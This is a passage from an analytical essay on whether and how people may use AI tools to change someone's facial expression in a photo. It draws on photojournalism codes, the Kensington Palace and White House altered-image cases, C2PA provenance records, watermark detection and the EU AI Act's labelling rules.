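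By 2026 some makers were appealing to creativity instead. At a question session in February, Hollister (2026), an editor at The Verge, asked Samsung executives about the divide between people who want AI in their photos and people who think it destroys trust in them. *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung's selling tickets* reports that they said people want to be more creative and Samsung has to help them, although it is now hard to tell real pictures from fake ones. Ana might enjoy changing a face because it is creative, but that doesn't explain why she should be allowed to change Ben's.

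### Who wants the smile

Most people like to look good in photographs, and a friend who fixes a bad one is usually doing them a favour. Google's *Group photos that everyone can agree on* collects testimonials that support this. Melissa Hague, a landscaper in Utah, had a group shot in which children were crying and an adult sneezed. Sam Nies, who has four teenagers who never smile at the same time, credits Best Take with the family's best Christmas card in decades. Google chose these customers, and each is praising a picture they put together themselves. None describes receiving a picture in which someone else had changed their face.

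The sneezing adult was very likely grateful for the edit anyway. People don't sneeze or blink on purpose, so Ana can fix either with little risk of overriding a choice. Changing Ben's closed mouth is riskier because he may have closed it on purpose.

Fowler's main objection was that a computer now helps decide which faces need changing, when many people, "particularly women", are tired of hearing that they should smile more. He feared that such software would standardise ideas of what happiness looks like. Chen replied that the suggestions were "based on desires we heard from users", including open eyes and a gaze towards the camera, and that users still chose the expression. That fairly answers the charge that the computer decides, but the users she meant are the people holding the phone. A woman who objects to being told to smile is objecting to what other people want her face to look like.

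A better reply is that photographers have long told people to smile, and an edit at least spares a woman the nagging. But someone told to smile can keep a straight face in the picture, and an edit removes that choice. The Washington Post article gives no figures on whether editors add smiles to women more often than to men, so the complaint rests on what the tool makes possible. Similar complaints are old, though. The Museum of Hoaxes' *A Man’s Portrait Retouched* quotes Robert Johnson and Arthur Brunel Chatwood, who in 1895 called judicious retouching "an absolute necessity" and in the same passage condemned the kind that made all faces alike.

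### Edits that stay in the album

If Ana never shows the picture to anyone, no viewer is deceived, Ben's reputation is unharmed, and Ana knows what she did. On this view, requiring Ana to ask Ben would give him a say over her keepsake that he doesn't have over her diary, where she can describe him as beaming. The law in many places also treats private uses more leniently than public ones. Even Farid, who was otherwise scathing about Google's talk of memories, said on WBUR that matching a photo to memory is "fine if you're sharing your photo with your family members".

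Asking can also be very burdensome. Fowler tried Best Take on a dozen children at his son's second birthday party. To get agreement for every face, he would have had to write to their parents about pictures that most of them might never look at. The burden depends on how many faces change, so this objection is serious when a phone automatically merges shots of a whole group. It is weak when Ana types Ben's name into an instruction, because she could message him just as quickly.

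The larger weakness is that people share these pictures. Nies's composite went out as a Christmas card. Reynolds told WBUR that a photo is a story "you tell someone else through the act of sharing it", a plausible account of family photography that makes it harder to defend the edits as private. Fowler reported that Google did not flag Best Take images, which sat in the user's collection and were shared like any others. If Ana posts the wedding pictures a year later, she may have forgotten which smile she added.

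Defenders can say that the edit does no harm until Ana posts the photo, and that she should reconsider it then. This seems right for a careful editor who keeps the original and remembers how the two differ. In defending the private edit this way, they concede that publishing it needs a separate justification.

### Drunk, grieving or afraid

Suppose Ana gives Ben half-closed eyes and a slack mouth, so that he looks drunk. He presumably doesn't want to look that way, and she doesn't remember him that way, so she can't justify the edit as flattering him or matching her memory. She might not even need to invent the face. A frame taken mid-blink can make a sober man look drunk, and Best Take could in principle borrow it. The picture would still be unkind, even though Ben really made that face within seconds of the other frames.

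Reynolds told Onyeukwu that his favourite use of the feature is to make a "worst take", in which everyone has a funny expression. A guest who doesn't know about the plan is only the butt of the joke, unlike friends who pull faces on purpose and are in on it.

Edits that add grief or fear are harder to judge, because retouchers did make people look graver. *Crow's Feet*, a lesson from an old photography course, explains how to subdue a smile by lowering the eyelid slightly with pencil, and warns that altering the shape of the lids is "treacherous ground" because the expression changes at once. If a photo caught Ben laughing at a joke during a memorial service, making him look solemn might be kind, and broadening his smile would be insulting. Defenders of the view therefore can't accept every happy edit and reject every sad one. Their reasons support changes that the person shown would probably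 welcome. They don't support making Ben look bereaved to win sympathy for a fundraiser, making him look frightened of the groom to amuse the other guests, or giving him a cheerful smile that he would hate.

Much then depends on Ana's guess about what Ben would want. Burrows and Colton were confident about such guesses. They wrote that the most difficult sitters were those who insisted on being taken "just as they are", and that the retoucher could still flatter them because they usually turned out not to mean it. But those sitters saw the print and could send it back. If Ben has told Ana to leave his face alone and she adds the smile anyway, she can hardly call it a favour to him. Her best remaining defence is that nobody else will see the photo.

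## The view that a picture offered as a record must not be altered

Most wedding pictures reach other people, and some of those people will take Ben's smile as evidence of how he felt that day. News photographers have a strict rule for pictures that people rely on in this way. They may improve how a picture looks but not change what it shows. On this view, anyone who presents a photograph as a record of an event should follow the same rule, whatever they do with pictures they keep to themselves.

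### Why consent does not lift the rule

The rule predates AI editing by decades. In 1990, when the Associated Press, a US news agency, was moving to digital processing, its executive photo editor told staff that the agency "does not alter photographs", as Nieman Reports recounts. The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), a US body for photojournalists, approved its first statement on digital manipulation the same year. The statement, reproduced in iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, condemns altering a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public". The photographer owes this duty to viewers, so the person in the picture can't waive it.

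Suppose a newspaper photographer catches a company director scowling as he leaves court after a fraud conviction. The director would happily agree to an edit that made him look remorseful. His consent would answer any complaint of his own, but readers, who had not agreed to the edit, would still form a false belief about how he took the verdict. An expression can be news in itself, and the Associated Press's *Telling the Story* reminds reporters that a smile or a gesture sometimes matters as much as the quotation it accompanies.

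Photographers' associations have applied the rule even where the people shown probably didn't mind. In January 2013 the office of Nancy Pelosi, who then led the Democrats in the US House of Representatives, released a group photo of the party's congresswomen with four latecomers pasted in. Pelosi defended it as an accurate historical record of who the women were. The NPPA and its White House counterpart still issued a joint statement about it, and UGA Visual Journalism's *NPPA, WHNPA Statement on Congressional Photo* answered "NO" to the question of whether anyone should ever manipulate a news photo. Pelosi was right about the membership, but the picture also showed all of the women standing together in the cold, which never happened.

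Reuters, another news agency, doesn't let sources vet images before publication because, according to its *Standards & Values*, that would breach its independence. Asking Ben to approve a wedding picture would be considerate, but a Reuters photographer who asked for the same approval on an assignment would break the agency's rules.

The person shown also has a claim not to be misrepresented. Under the NPPA's current code, photographers must not manipulate images in ways that can "mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects", and they must treat subjects with respect and dignity. Consent might settle the subject's complaint about misrepresentation, but the edit could still mislead viewers about what happened.

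### What news organisations allow

AP allows its photographers to crop a picture, convert it to greyscale, tone it normally, lighten or darken parts of it, and remove dust and scratches. It forbids them to blur the background or even correct red-eye, a change Ben would hardly notice if Ana made it to a photo of him.

The NPPA's Best of Photojournalism contest has similar rules. Entrants may correct colours and remove dust, but they may not turn a grey sky blue, or add, move or remove any object or person. They also may not extend a picture beyond its original edge, which would rule out the kind of resizing that Nine blamed for the changes to Georgie Purcell's body. If the judges are suspicious, they can demand the image as the camera recorded it.

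Reuters allows "no additions or deletions" and bans using tone or colour to mislead. It told CBS News that its staff may use Photoshop's cloning tool, which copies one part of a picture over another, only to remove dust. Agence France-Presse (AFP) forbids staging, manipulation or editing that gives a "misleading or false picture of events", according to The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is ‘too edited’*. Getty Images, which sells news pictures and commercial stock, also bans altered content in its news pictures. In 2010 it dropped a freelance photographer who had edited out a caddie behind a golfer.

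These organisations enforce the rule even when the change seems trivial. In January 2014 AP cut ties with the photographer Narciso Contreras, who had shared a Pulitzer Prize for pictures of the war in Syria, because he had erased a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photograph of a rebel fighter. The camera had no bearing on the fighting. But AP's customers can't inspect each picture themselves, and if an agency allowed harmless deletions, they would have to trust its photographers to judge what is harmless.

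Generative tools have mostly led organisations to spell out what the old rule already implied. Barrett explains in *Standards around generative AI* that AP doesn't alter any element of a photo, so it doesn't allow staff to add or subtract elements with generative AI either. The University of Georgia's visual journalism programme considers the NPPA's code broad enough to forbid generated imagery, but still urges organisations to be explicit. Getty stopped accepting AI-generated pictures from contributors in 2022. World Press Photo, which runs an international photojournalism contest, concluded in 2023 that generative tools cannot create photographs. Its 2026 rules disqualify any entry made with generative fill and limit the use of smartphone features, according to AI Directory.

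Under any of these rules, a generated smile is an addition, and so is a smile that Best Take copies from the next frame. Google's defence that Ben really smiled would not help a news photographer, because the rules also require everything in the picture to have happened at the same moment. The photographer could, however, publish the frame in which Ben smiled.

None of these organisations has any authority over Ana. NPPA members accept the code when they join, according to Haynes Boone's *NPPA Adds Anti-Harassment Standard to Code of Ethics* (2017). AP's and Reuters' rules apply to the people who work for them, and Reuters can dismiss those who break the rule, while contest organisers can disqualify only entrants. Many newsrooms have no written policy. For *The Integrity of the Image*, a World Press Photo study, Campbell (2014) contacted media organisations around the world and received only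 two written policies from outside North America. However, people in the industry largely agreed on the difference between adjusting a picture and manipulating it.

### What portrait and wedding photographers owe

Codes of conduct from associations of portrait and wedding photographers are mainly about treating customers fairly, with honest advertising, clear contracts and respect for copyright. The associations have little reason to forbid retouching, because customers often pay for it. A photographer who edited a wedding album picture to open the groom's eyes would be doing the job well, and the customer might expect it.

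News organisations distinguish to some extent between pictures offered as a record and other pictures. Best of Photojournalism lets entrants construct portraits, provided the captions identify them as portraits and the pictures don't look like naturally occurring events. The Conversation calls portraits a grey area. A press photographer may position the sitter but may not retouch the result, while fashion and celebrity outlets are less strict. Getty's commercial photographers may retouch a model's skin, but since 2017 they may not make the model's body look thinner or larger.

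Neither approach gives a wedding guest much protection. The wedding photographer answers to the couple who are paying, and the news photographer answers mainly to readers, but Ben is neither a customer nor a reader. If a professional rather than Ana had taken the picture, the couple could have asked for a smile to be added to his face without breaking their contract.

### The Princess of Wales's family photo

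The two approaches came into conflict on 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain, when Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. The palace credited it to her husband, Prince William. It was the first official picture of her since her abdominal surgery in January, and speculation about her health was widespread.

Within hours AP, AFP, Reuters and Getty had issued "kill orders", telling their customers to stop using the picture. AP pointed to Princess Charlotte's left hand, where part of her sleeve didn't line up. Britain's own agency, PA Media, withdrew the picture the next day after failing to get an explanation from the palace. Catherine then apologised on social media, writing that "like many amateur photographers, I do occasionally experiment with editing". The palace did not release the original. Later that month she announced that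 she was being treated for cancer.

Nobody has shown that the edit changed an expression. Hany Farid, the Berkeley professor, suggested at the time that the errors could have come from simple retouching or from software merging several frames so that everyone was smiling. If software did merge frames, the picture was much like those Google encourages parents to make.

Catherine said she had edited the picture herself, and the only other people in it were her children, so a complaint about consent would have been weak. The agencies withdrew it anyway, because the palace had given it to the world's press as a current photograph of someone whose condition was of public interest. The Conversation argues that "even family portraits of public figures become historical documents". That is persuasive in this case, because many people were studying the picture for signs of her condition.

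The withdrawal also did harm, because it turned a misaligned cuff into an international story and fed the speculation about a woman who was ill. But the agencies didn't know what else had been changed, and the palace wouldn't show them. For a news agency, one altered picture raises doubts about the rest, and AFP's global news director said afterwards that the agency no longer regarded Kensington Palace as a trusted source.

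### The arrest photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong

The other case is definitely an expression edit. Nekima Levy Armstrong is a civil rights lawyer and a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. On Sunday 18 January 2026 she helped lead a protest that disrupted a service at Cities Church in St Paul, Minnesota, where one of the pastors is also an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Federal agents arrested her the following Thursday.

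*White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, an AP fact check in the San Mateo Daily Journal, gives the times of three posts on X that morning. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the arrest at 9:28 Eastern time. At 10:21, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a picture of Levy Armstrong, her expression neutral, walking in front of an agent. At 10:54, the White House posted what looked like the same picture, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing, with tears on her face. The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and said she had been arrested for "orchestrating church riots". Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

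The agent's badge hangs in the same position in both pictures, and the same lights shine through the curtain, so the White House can't simply have used a different frame. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that the second version also darkened her skin. It reported that The New York Times had made nearly identical images by asking Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to alter Noem's picture. The Intercept reported that checks for Google's hidden watermark gave inconsistent results.

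EFF argued that the only reason to darken her skin would be to reinforce racial stereotypes. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI editor could have darkened it without being asked. But the editors that Seo and colleagues tested usually lightened skin, which makes this explanation less convincing. Without the prompt, nobody outside the White House can tell whether the darkening was requested.

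Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, replied on X, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." When reporters asked whether the photo had been altered, the press office sent them a link to his post, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account often posts memes to communicate its message (*White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*), and neither Dorr nor the spokesperson claimed in these replies that the protester had cried.

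Levy Armstrong countered the altered picture with a video of the arrest that her husband had filmed. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that the video runs for more than seven minutes and that she never appears to cry in it. She asks the agents to treat her with dignity and asks one of them to stop recording her. He assures her that the footage won't be on Twitter and says, "We don't want to create a false narrative." She later told CNN that the agent had smirked, and that she learned of the altered picture from her husband while she was in custody. Mediaite's *Woman In AI-Altered Image Posted By White House* suggests that both published images were stills from footage like this.

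The NPPA condemned the post in a statement printed in PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026). The association objected to altering editorial content "for any purpose that misrepresents subjects or events", a phrase broad enough to include humour. The NPPA could do little more than object, because the White House is not a member.

The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* reports that in February her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, cited the picture as evidence of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith" when he asked the court for looser release conditions. He had already complained that it would prejudice potential jurors. A juror who remembers her weeping in the picture may take it as a sign of fear or guilt, but she was not weeping and, by Kushner's account, was calm.

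### Framing, timing and selection

Critics of the rule point out that an unaltered photograph can mislead as badly as an altered one. Levy Armstrong presumably blinked and grimaced during those seven minutes. An official who wanted her to look distressed might have found a suitable frame and published it untouched, without breaking any rule about additions or deletions. A tight crop can also mislead, and a low angle can make an ordinary frown look menacing.

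Photojournalists don't deny this. Under the NPPA's code, they should also give context and avoid stereotyping, and Reuters forbids its photographers to stage events or direct the people in them. These duties are harder to enforce than a ban on alteration, because whether a frame is representative is a matter of judgement, while a judge with the original file can usually establish in a minute whether somebody added tears.

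Choosing a misleading frame and altering one also differ in what the published picture can still prove. A badly chosen frame shows something that did happen, if only for a thirtieth of a second, and someone with the frames before and after it can put it back in context. Generated tears can't be put in context this way because the camera never recorded them. An editor choosing among real frames is limited by how the person behaved, while one who can generate an expression is not. This doesn't excuse a misleading selection, but it's a good reason to have an additional rule against alteration.

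### Adjustment, illustration and memes

Photographers also disagree about where adjustment ends and manipulation begins. World Press Photo disqualified Stepan Rudik, a 2010 winner, after he removed a stray foot from the background of a picture. Sterile Eye's *Rules of Manipulation* (2011) reports his argument that turning a colour photo black and white could itself count as a large manipulation. He had a point, since AP lets its photographers convert a photo to black and white but not remove red-eye. In 2015 World Press Photo disqualified 20% of the entries that reached a late round, according to The Verge Today's *Reuters raw photos ban worldwide* (2015), so even professionals competing for a prize often misjudge or ignore the limits on editing.

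Most of this dispute is about toning, such as how dark a sky may be, and editors can disagree about that in good faith. It hardly affects expression edits, because a changed mouth is much harder to see as a toning decision.

The boundary between a record and an illustration causes more trouble. In 1994 Time put a darkened police photograph of O.J. Simpson on its cover and credited it inside as a photo-illustration. Newsweek ran the same photograph undarkened that week, and readers who saw the two side by side were furious with Time. The credit was accurate, but few people look for a credit before they form an impression of a face. AP avoids the problem by requiring any composite it makes to clearly look like a graphic.

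Calling the arrest photo a meme is a version of the same defence, since nobody treats a meme as a record. The defence is somewhat plausible, because regular followers of the White House account might have recognised the joke. In July 2025 the White House had already edited the official portrait of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, to show him crying, and called him "Cryin' Jimmy". Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that people who spend their lives online would spot the meme instantly.

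But Henry also said that grandparents may not understand it and will ask their families about it "because it looks real". He meant this as praise for the strategy, but it fails as a defence against the charge of deception because it relies on some viewers being fooled. The nickname and the stock portrait gave the Gomez picture away, whereas a government account posted the arrest photo with news of a real arrest and no visible mark. Common Dreams observed that the change was too subtle to notice without the original. David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, told Huamani that the word "meme" seemed intended to shield officials from criticism.

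Whether a picture counts as a record is better judged by what the person posting it invites viewers to believe than only by what they end up believing. The White House invited viewers to believe that a named woman had wept when agents arrested her. If only viewers' beliefs counted, an account that posted enough fakes would eventually fool nobody and could then alter whatever it liked.

The artist Phillip Toledano has argued that the era when a newspaper picture proved something has given way to one of "historical surrealism". PetaPixel's *Photography’s Truth Is Under Attack and Giving Up Is Not an Option* (2026) covers a rebuttal by Mickey Osterreicher, the NPPA's general counsel. The arrest gives Osterreicher some support. Noem's unaltered photo exposed the edit almost at once, and the husband's video confirmed it the next day. Both worked as records because people still had grounds to believe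 them. EFF worries about a future case in which nobody posts the original first.

### Whether Ana's photo is a record

By the same test, Ana's picture is a record if she posts it as a photo of the wedding without mentioning the edit, because she is then inviting people to believe that the day looked like this. It is a good record of who came and what they wore, but a weaker one of how they felt, because viewers know that people smile in group photos when told to.

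The smile would mislead people more in a candid shot. If Ana edited Ben to beam during the groom's speech, guests who weren't watching him would reasonably conclude that he had enjoyed it. His sister, who knows that their father died a month earlier, might conclude that he was coping well and put off ringing him. Few people expect the faces in an advertisement to be candid, so the record view gives little reason to object to the edit there, although Ben may mind that use more than any other.

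The Gomez picture shows the same gap. Perhaps nobody believed the congressman had cried, in which case the edit ridiculed him without deceiving anyone. Kushner called the edit of his client "a huge insult", and it would still have been one if the picture had been clearly labeled "meme". A rule meant to protect viewers can't fully explain that complaint.

AP's standard is too strict for Ana, since it wouldn't let her fix Ben's red eyes. The reasonable part of the view is that she shouldn't let people rely on a smile that never happened. She can't control who will rely on it later. If Ben goes missing or wins an election, a newspaper may take his picture from her page, and its editors will have no reason to suspect that the smile was edited. Ana can avoid this by posting the frame in which he isn't smiling, or by telling people that she changed the picture.

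## The view that edits should be marked

People who think edits should be marked would let Ana change Ben's face and share the result, as long as viewers can find out that she did. If she writes "I gave Ben a smile" under the picture, no guest who reads it will take the smile as evidence that he enjoyed the day.

The rule has practical advantages. Parents can keep their one good family photo, and nobody has to judge whether an edit is flattering or cruel. Ana also doesn't have to decide in advance whether her picture is a keepsake or a record, which helps because a picture can change from one to the other.

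But captions are easily lost, as when Ben's aunt saves the picture and forwards it without the caption. Supporters of marking therefore want information that travels with the file. This can be a provenance record, which is attached to the file and describes how it was made and edited, or a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the pixels that a detector can read. Apps and social networks can use either one to decide when to show a visible label.

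### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the leading standard for provenance records, which apps show to users as Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how version 2.4 of the standard applies to pictures that people make or change with AI.

The record starts with assertions, or statements about the file, such as when an app opened it and what the app did to it. The app lists these assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can use the signer's public key to check whether anyone has altered the claim since.

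One assertion links the record to the picture using a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file's data. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so if someone attached an untouched photo's record to Ana's edit, checking software would report a mismatch.

Every record also needs a list of actions, which starts with either "created" or "opened". Ana's list starts with "opened" because she began with an existing photograph. Her record includes that photograph as an ingredient. If her phone signed the photograph when she took it, viewers can check that earlier record too.

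For an AI edit, the record also needs a source type. This is a code from a list kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. One code is for pictures that AI made entirely, without working from an existing picture. The code that fits Ana's edit is "composite with trained algorithmic media", which covers a photograph that someone has enhanced or corrected with a generative model. In simplified form, her record might look like this:

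| Part of the record | Content for Ana's edit | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | The original wedding photo, as the parent of this one | Yes |
| First action | Opened | Yes |
| Second action | Edited at 18:03 with the photo app | Yes |
| Source type | Composite with trained algorithmic media | Yes |
| Changed region | A rectangle around Ben's face | Recommended |
| AI details | Type and name of the model, guided by a prompt | No |
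| Prompt | "Make Ben smile" | No |
| Hash | A string calculated from the finished file | Yes |
| Signature | Made with the app maker's key | Yes |

C2PA's examples are inconsistent about the source type for edits of existing pictures. One uses the composite code, while another uses the code for pictures made entirely by AI. A platform that reads only the source type could tell viewers that the second picture is wholly synthetic.

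The record is easily lost, because a screenshot of Ana's picture is a new file without it. Checking software can detect a false record, but it has nothing to check when the record is gone, so a missing record is not evidence that a photograph is unaltered.

### What the record leaves out

If Ana's app fills in only the required parts of the record, a viewer learns that someone opened a photograph and edited it with generative AI at 18:03. The record would be the same if she had removed a fence post behind Ben.

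The optional region could narrow this down, and C2PA gives the modification of a face as an example of when to include it. But an app may omit the region if it doesn't work with clearly defined areas. Many editing tools regenerate the whole picture, so an accurate region for Ana's edit could cover the entire frame, including the bride. A prompt would be more informative, and so would a list of the older pictures that guided the model, which C2PA also says apps should record. From that list, Ben's friends might learn that his smile came from a barbecue three summers ago.

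None of these fields shows whether Ben agreed. The white paper discusses consent only for the person who wrote the prompt, in this case Ana. It advises apps to get her consent before storing the text, which may contain personal information.

Related standards come a little closer to recording consent. IPTC's photo metadata has one field for the names of people shown in a picture and another for whether they have signed model releases. A release may cover alteration, but the field doesn't record this separately. A C2PA extension written by the Creator Assertions Working Group records whether AI developers may train on a picture, but not whether anyone agreed to an edit already made.

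C2PA also lets developers add their own fields, so an app could add a box for "the person shown agreed". If Ana ticked it, the signature would prove that the app had recorded her answer, but not that the answer was true. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* says the system's trust model depends on trust in the signer, which here would be a company that has never spoken to Ben. C2PA's *Content Credentials* likewise says the standard checks only that a record is valid, belongs to the file and has not been tampered with, not whether its contents are good or bad.

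Ben could in principle sign a statement himself. But then every copy of the picture would contain his name and his decision about his face, and he might object to that more than to the smile.

### How a watermark works

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. An app could, for example, shift the brightness of every pixel up or down by 1 according to a secret pattern. To find the mark, a detector measures how far each pixel differs from its neighbours, counts the difference as positive if it goes in the pattern's direction and negative if it doesn't, and averages the results. The average should be near 0 in an unmarked picture and near 1 in a marked one.

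Chance variation makes a mark harder to detect in a small area. If pixels typically differ from their neighbours by 10 levels, the average will vary by about 10/√n, where n is the number of pixels. For a picture with a million pixels, that is 0.01, so an average of 1 is clear evidence of the mark. For a face 40 pixels wide and 40 high, it is 0.25. If compression then removes three quarters of each shift, the expected average in the marked face also falls to 0.25, and the detector can't reliably tell the mark from chance. It could still detect the same damaged mark if the mark covered the whole picture.

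Google's more sophisticated watermark, SynthID, uses one neural network trained to embed the signal and another trained to detect it after common changes such as cropping, filters and compression. But the detector still needs a threshold, and lowering it to catch more marked pictures also produces more false alarms.

The mask that protects the other guests from unrequested changes can also weaken the watermark. If the model watermarks its output and the app then restores the original photograph around Ben's face, the watermark is lost everywhere except on his face. The app can avoid this by adding the watermark last.

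Google puts its SynthID watermark in pictures from its Gemini image models and lets people check for it in the Gemini app. Other companies are adopting it. In July 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, OpenAI and Nvidia among Google's partners in this work. Wider use would help, because a detector that recognises only one company's watermark can't identify edits made with other companies' tools.

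### The checks on the arrest photo

The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying was a public test of SynthID. When The Intercept first ran it through Google's detection tool in January 2026, the result indicated that someone had altered it with Google's AI. Google then asked for further tests, which gave inconsistent results, including one that indicated the image was authentic. A Google spokesperson told The Intercept, "We're trying to understand the discrepancy", but did not answer repeated questions about it. The Intercept changed its article and headline two days after publication.

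The copies may have differed in size or compression, leaving a weak signal just above the threshold in one test and just below it in another. The first result could also have been a false alarm. Without an explanation from Google, outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

The answer "authentic" was wrong in any case, because the comparison with Kristi Noem's earlier post had already exposed the edit. A watermark check can't establish that a picture is authentic, only that the check found no mark from a particular company. The New York Times had made nearly identical images with both Gemini and Grok, so even a reliable finding that Google's mark was absent wouldn't have ruled out other tools. A detector should report "no Google watermark found", since many people would take "authentic" to mean that the tears were real.

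### Labels on phones and social networks

A year after Best Take's release, Fisher (2024) announced in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos* that Google Photos would show when someone had edited a photo with Google AI. Tools such as Magic Editor already recorded these edits in the file's IPTC metadata, and Google now displayed that record beside details such as the file name, location and backup status. Google also said it would use the metadata to identify pictures that combine several frames without generative AI, including those made with Best Take.

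That was an improvement, but few people check a wedding photo's file name before forming an impression of the guests. In September 2025, Google went further with the Pixel 10 by attaching Content Credentials to every photo from the phone's own camera app, whether or not AI had edited it. If this becomes common, credentials will give viewers a reason to trust an unedited picture, so they won't have to rely on the absence of a warning.

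Meta tried a more visible label in May 2024, when it began marking posts on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI", partly based on metadata in the files. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his picture of a basketball game and suspected that a change in Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label on AI-edited pictures into a menu but kept it in view on AI-generated ones.

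People reasonably complained that Meta's "Made with AI" label was a poor description of lightly retouched photographs. But a photograph with an edited expression is also a real photograph with a small AI change, so Meta's new policy put generated smiles in the same category as repaired backgrounds and made the label for both harder to find.

Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social networks. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had placed on several large platforms received a label. Both tests used entirely AI-generated content, so their results can't be applied directly to edited photographs,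 but platforms that fail to label a wholly synthetic video seem unlikely to do better with a photo in which AI changed only someone's expression.

### How people read the labels

A visible label can also mislead. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. People tended to assume that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. If viewers read photo labels the same way, some guests will wonder whether Ben was at the wedding.

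Labels can also affect how people see pictures without them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. This would be a serious problem for photographs if platforms labelled only a minority of edits, because people would trust the unlabelled edits more than they should. But neither study tested faces or expressions, and people may judge a friend's photo differently from a news headline.

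### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the most detailed legal version of this view. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a late amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but not its transparency duties. The amendment did give companies until 2 December 2026 to add marks if their generative systems were on the market before 2 August. That deadline has passed, so existing photo editors now have to comply as well as new ones.

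The article gives providers and deployers different duties. Providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, must mark generated or manipulated pictures in a form that software can read, and must make a means of detection available. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must disclose deep fakes in a way that viewers can see without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark isn't enough.

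Ana is not a provider, and she is usually not a deployer either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, even if they post a deep fake on social media. One of its examples is a family Christmas card. The company whose tool made the picture must mark the file, but the family doesn't have to tell recipients that AI was used.

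The hidden mark helps only people who check for it. The Commission says viewers must get the result of a detection check when they decide to verify a picture, which assumes they already have some doubt about it. Article 50 does not require social networks that only pass on other people's pictures to show the mark, though the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, includes prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks.

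The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a recognised way to comply. Providers commit to marking their output and not removing marks, and they can choose whether to give fuller information about a picture's history. They generally have to combine signed metadata with a watermark because, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes, no single technique is currently enough. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's criteria for the metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

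About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the providers, and Getty Images among the deployers. The Commission has also designed icons that deployers may use. Companies that don't sign still have to obey Article 50. The maximum fine for breaking it is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small companies.

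### Whether an added smile counts

Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the meaning of a picture substantially the same. The European Commission's examples include removing red-eye, minor cropping, small colour corrections and filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape. Nine blamed this last kind of edit for the changes to Georgie Purcell's body. Providers must mark edits that alter someone's body shape or skin colour, replace a face or make a "substantial facial modification". The Commission doesn't say in its guidelines whether adding a smile counts as substantial.

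The Commission's test is whether an edit changes the picture's meaning, style or intent, and it sets no minimum size. A smile changes what the picture conveys about Ben's mood, so the better reading is that the provider must mark it, though a company could argue that the edit is too small because it affects only part of one face. Opening his eyes after a blink is closer to removing red-eye. If he had closed them in prayer, opening them would change the meaning, but the software can't easily tell the two cases apart, so a cautious provider would mark both.

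The guidelines can require a mark even when Best Take uses a face from the next frame instead of generating a new expression. Although they exclude systems that merely arrange existing content, they require marks on composites that change how a picture represents people or events. A blended picture that puts Ben's laugh next to a crying woman fits that description, even though the camera recorded both faces.

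The visible label depends on a different definition, that of a deep fake. A deep fake is a picture, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI, that resembles real people, things or events, and that viewers could wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The editor need not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission says cosmetic adjustments may fall outside the definition if they make little difference to how people judge the picture's authenticity. It also says authenticity includes people's actual behaviour. Whitening Ben's teeth would therefore usually be cosmetic, but making him beam during the groom's speech would show behaviour that never occurred.

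If an advertising company adds Ben's smile to make him look pleased with a product, the company is a deployer and should probably label the picture. If Ana adds the smile at home and later sells the picture, her edit may not count as professional, because the Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings someone a regular economic benefit, and a single sale may not qualify. A company that only distributes pictures made by others isn't a deployer either. Article 50 may therefore not require Ana or the distributor to label the smile, although other laws on advertising and personal images may apply. This looks like a gap in the rule, because viewers see the same false endorsement whoever made the edit.

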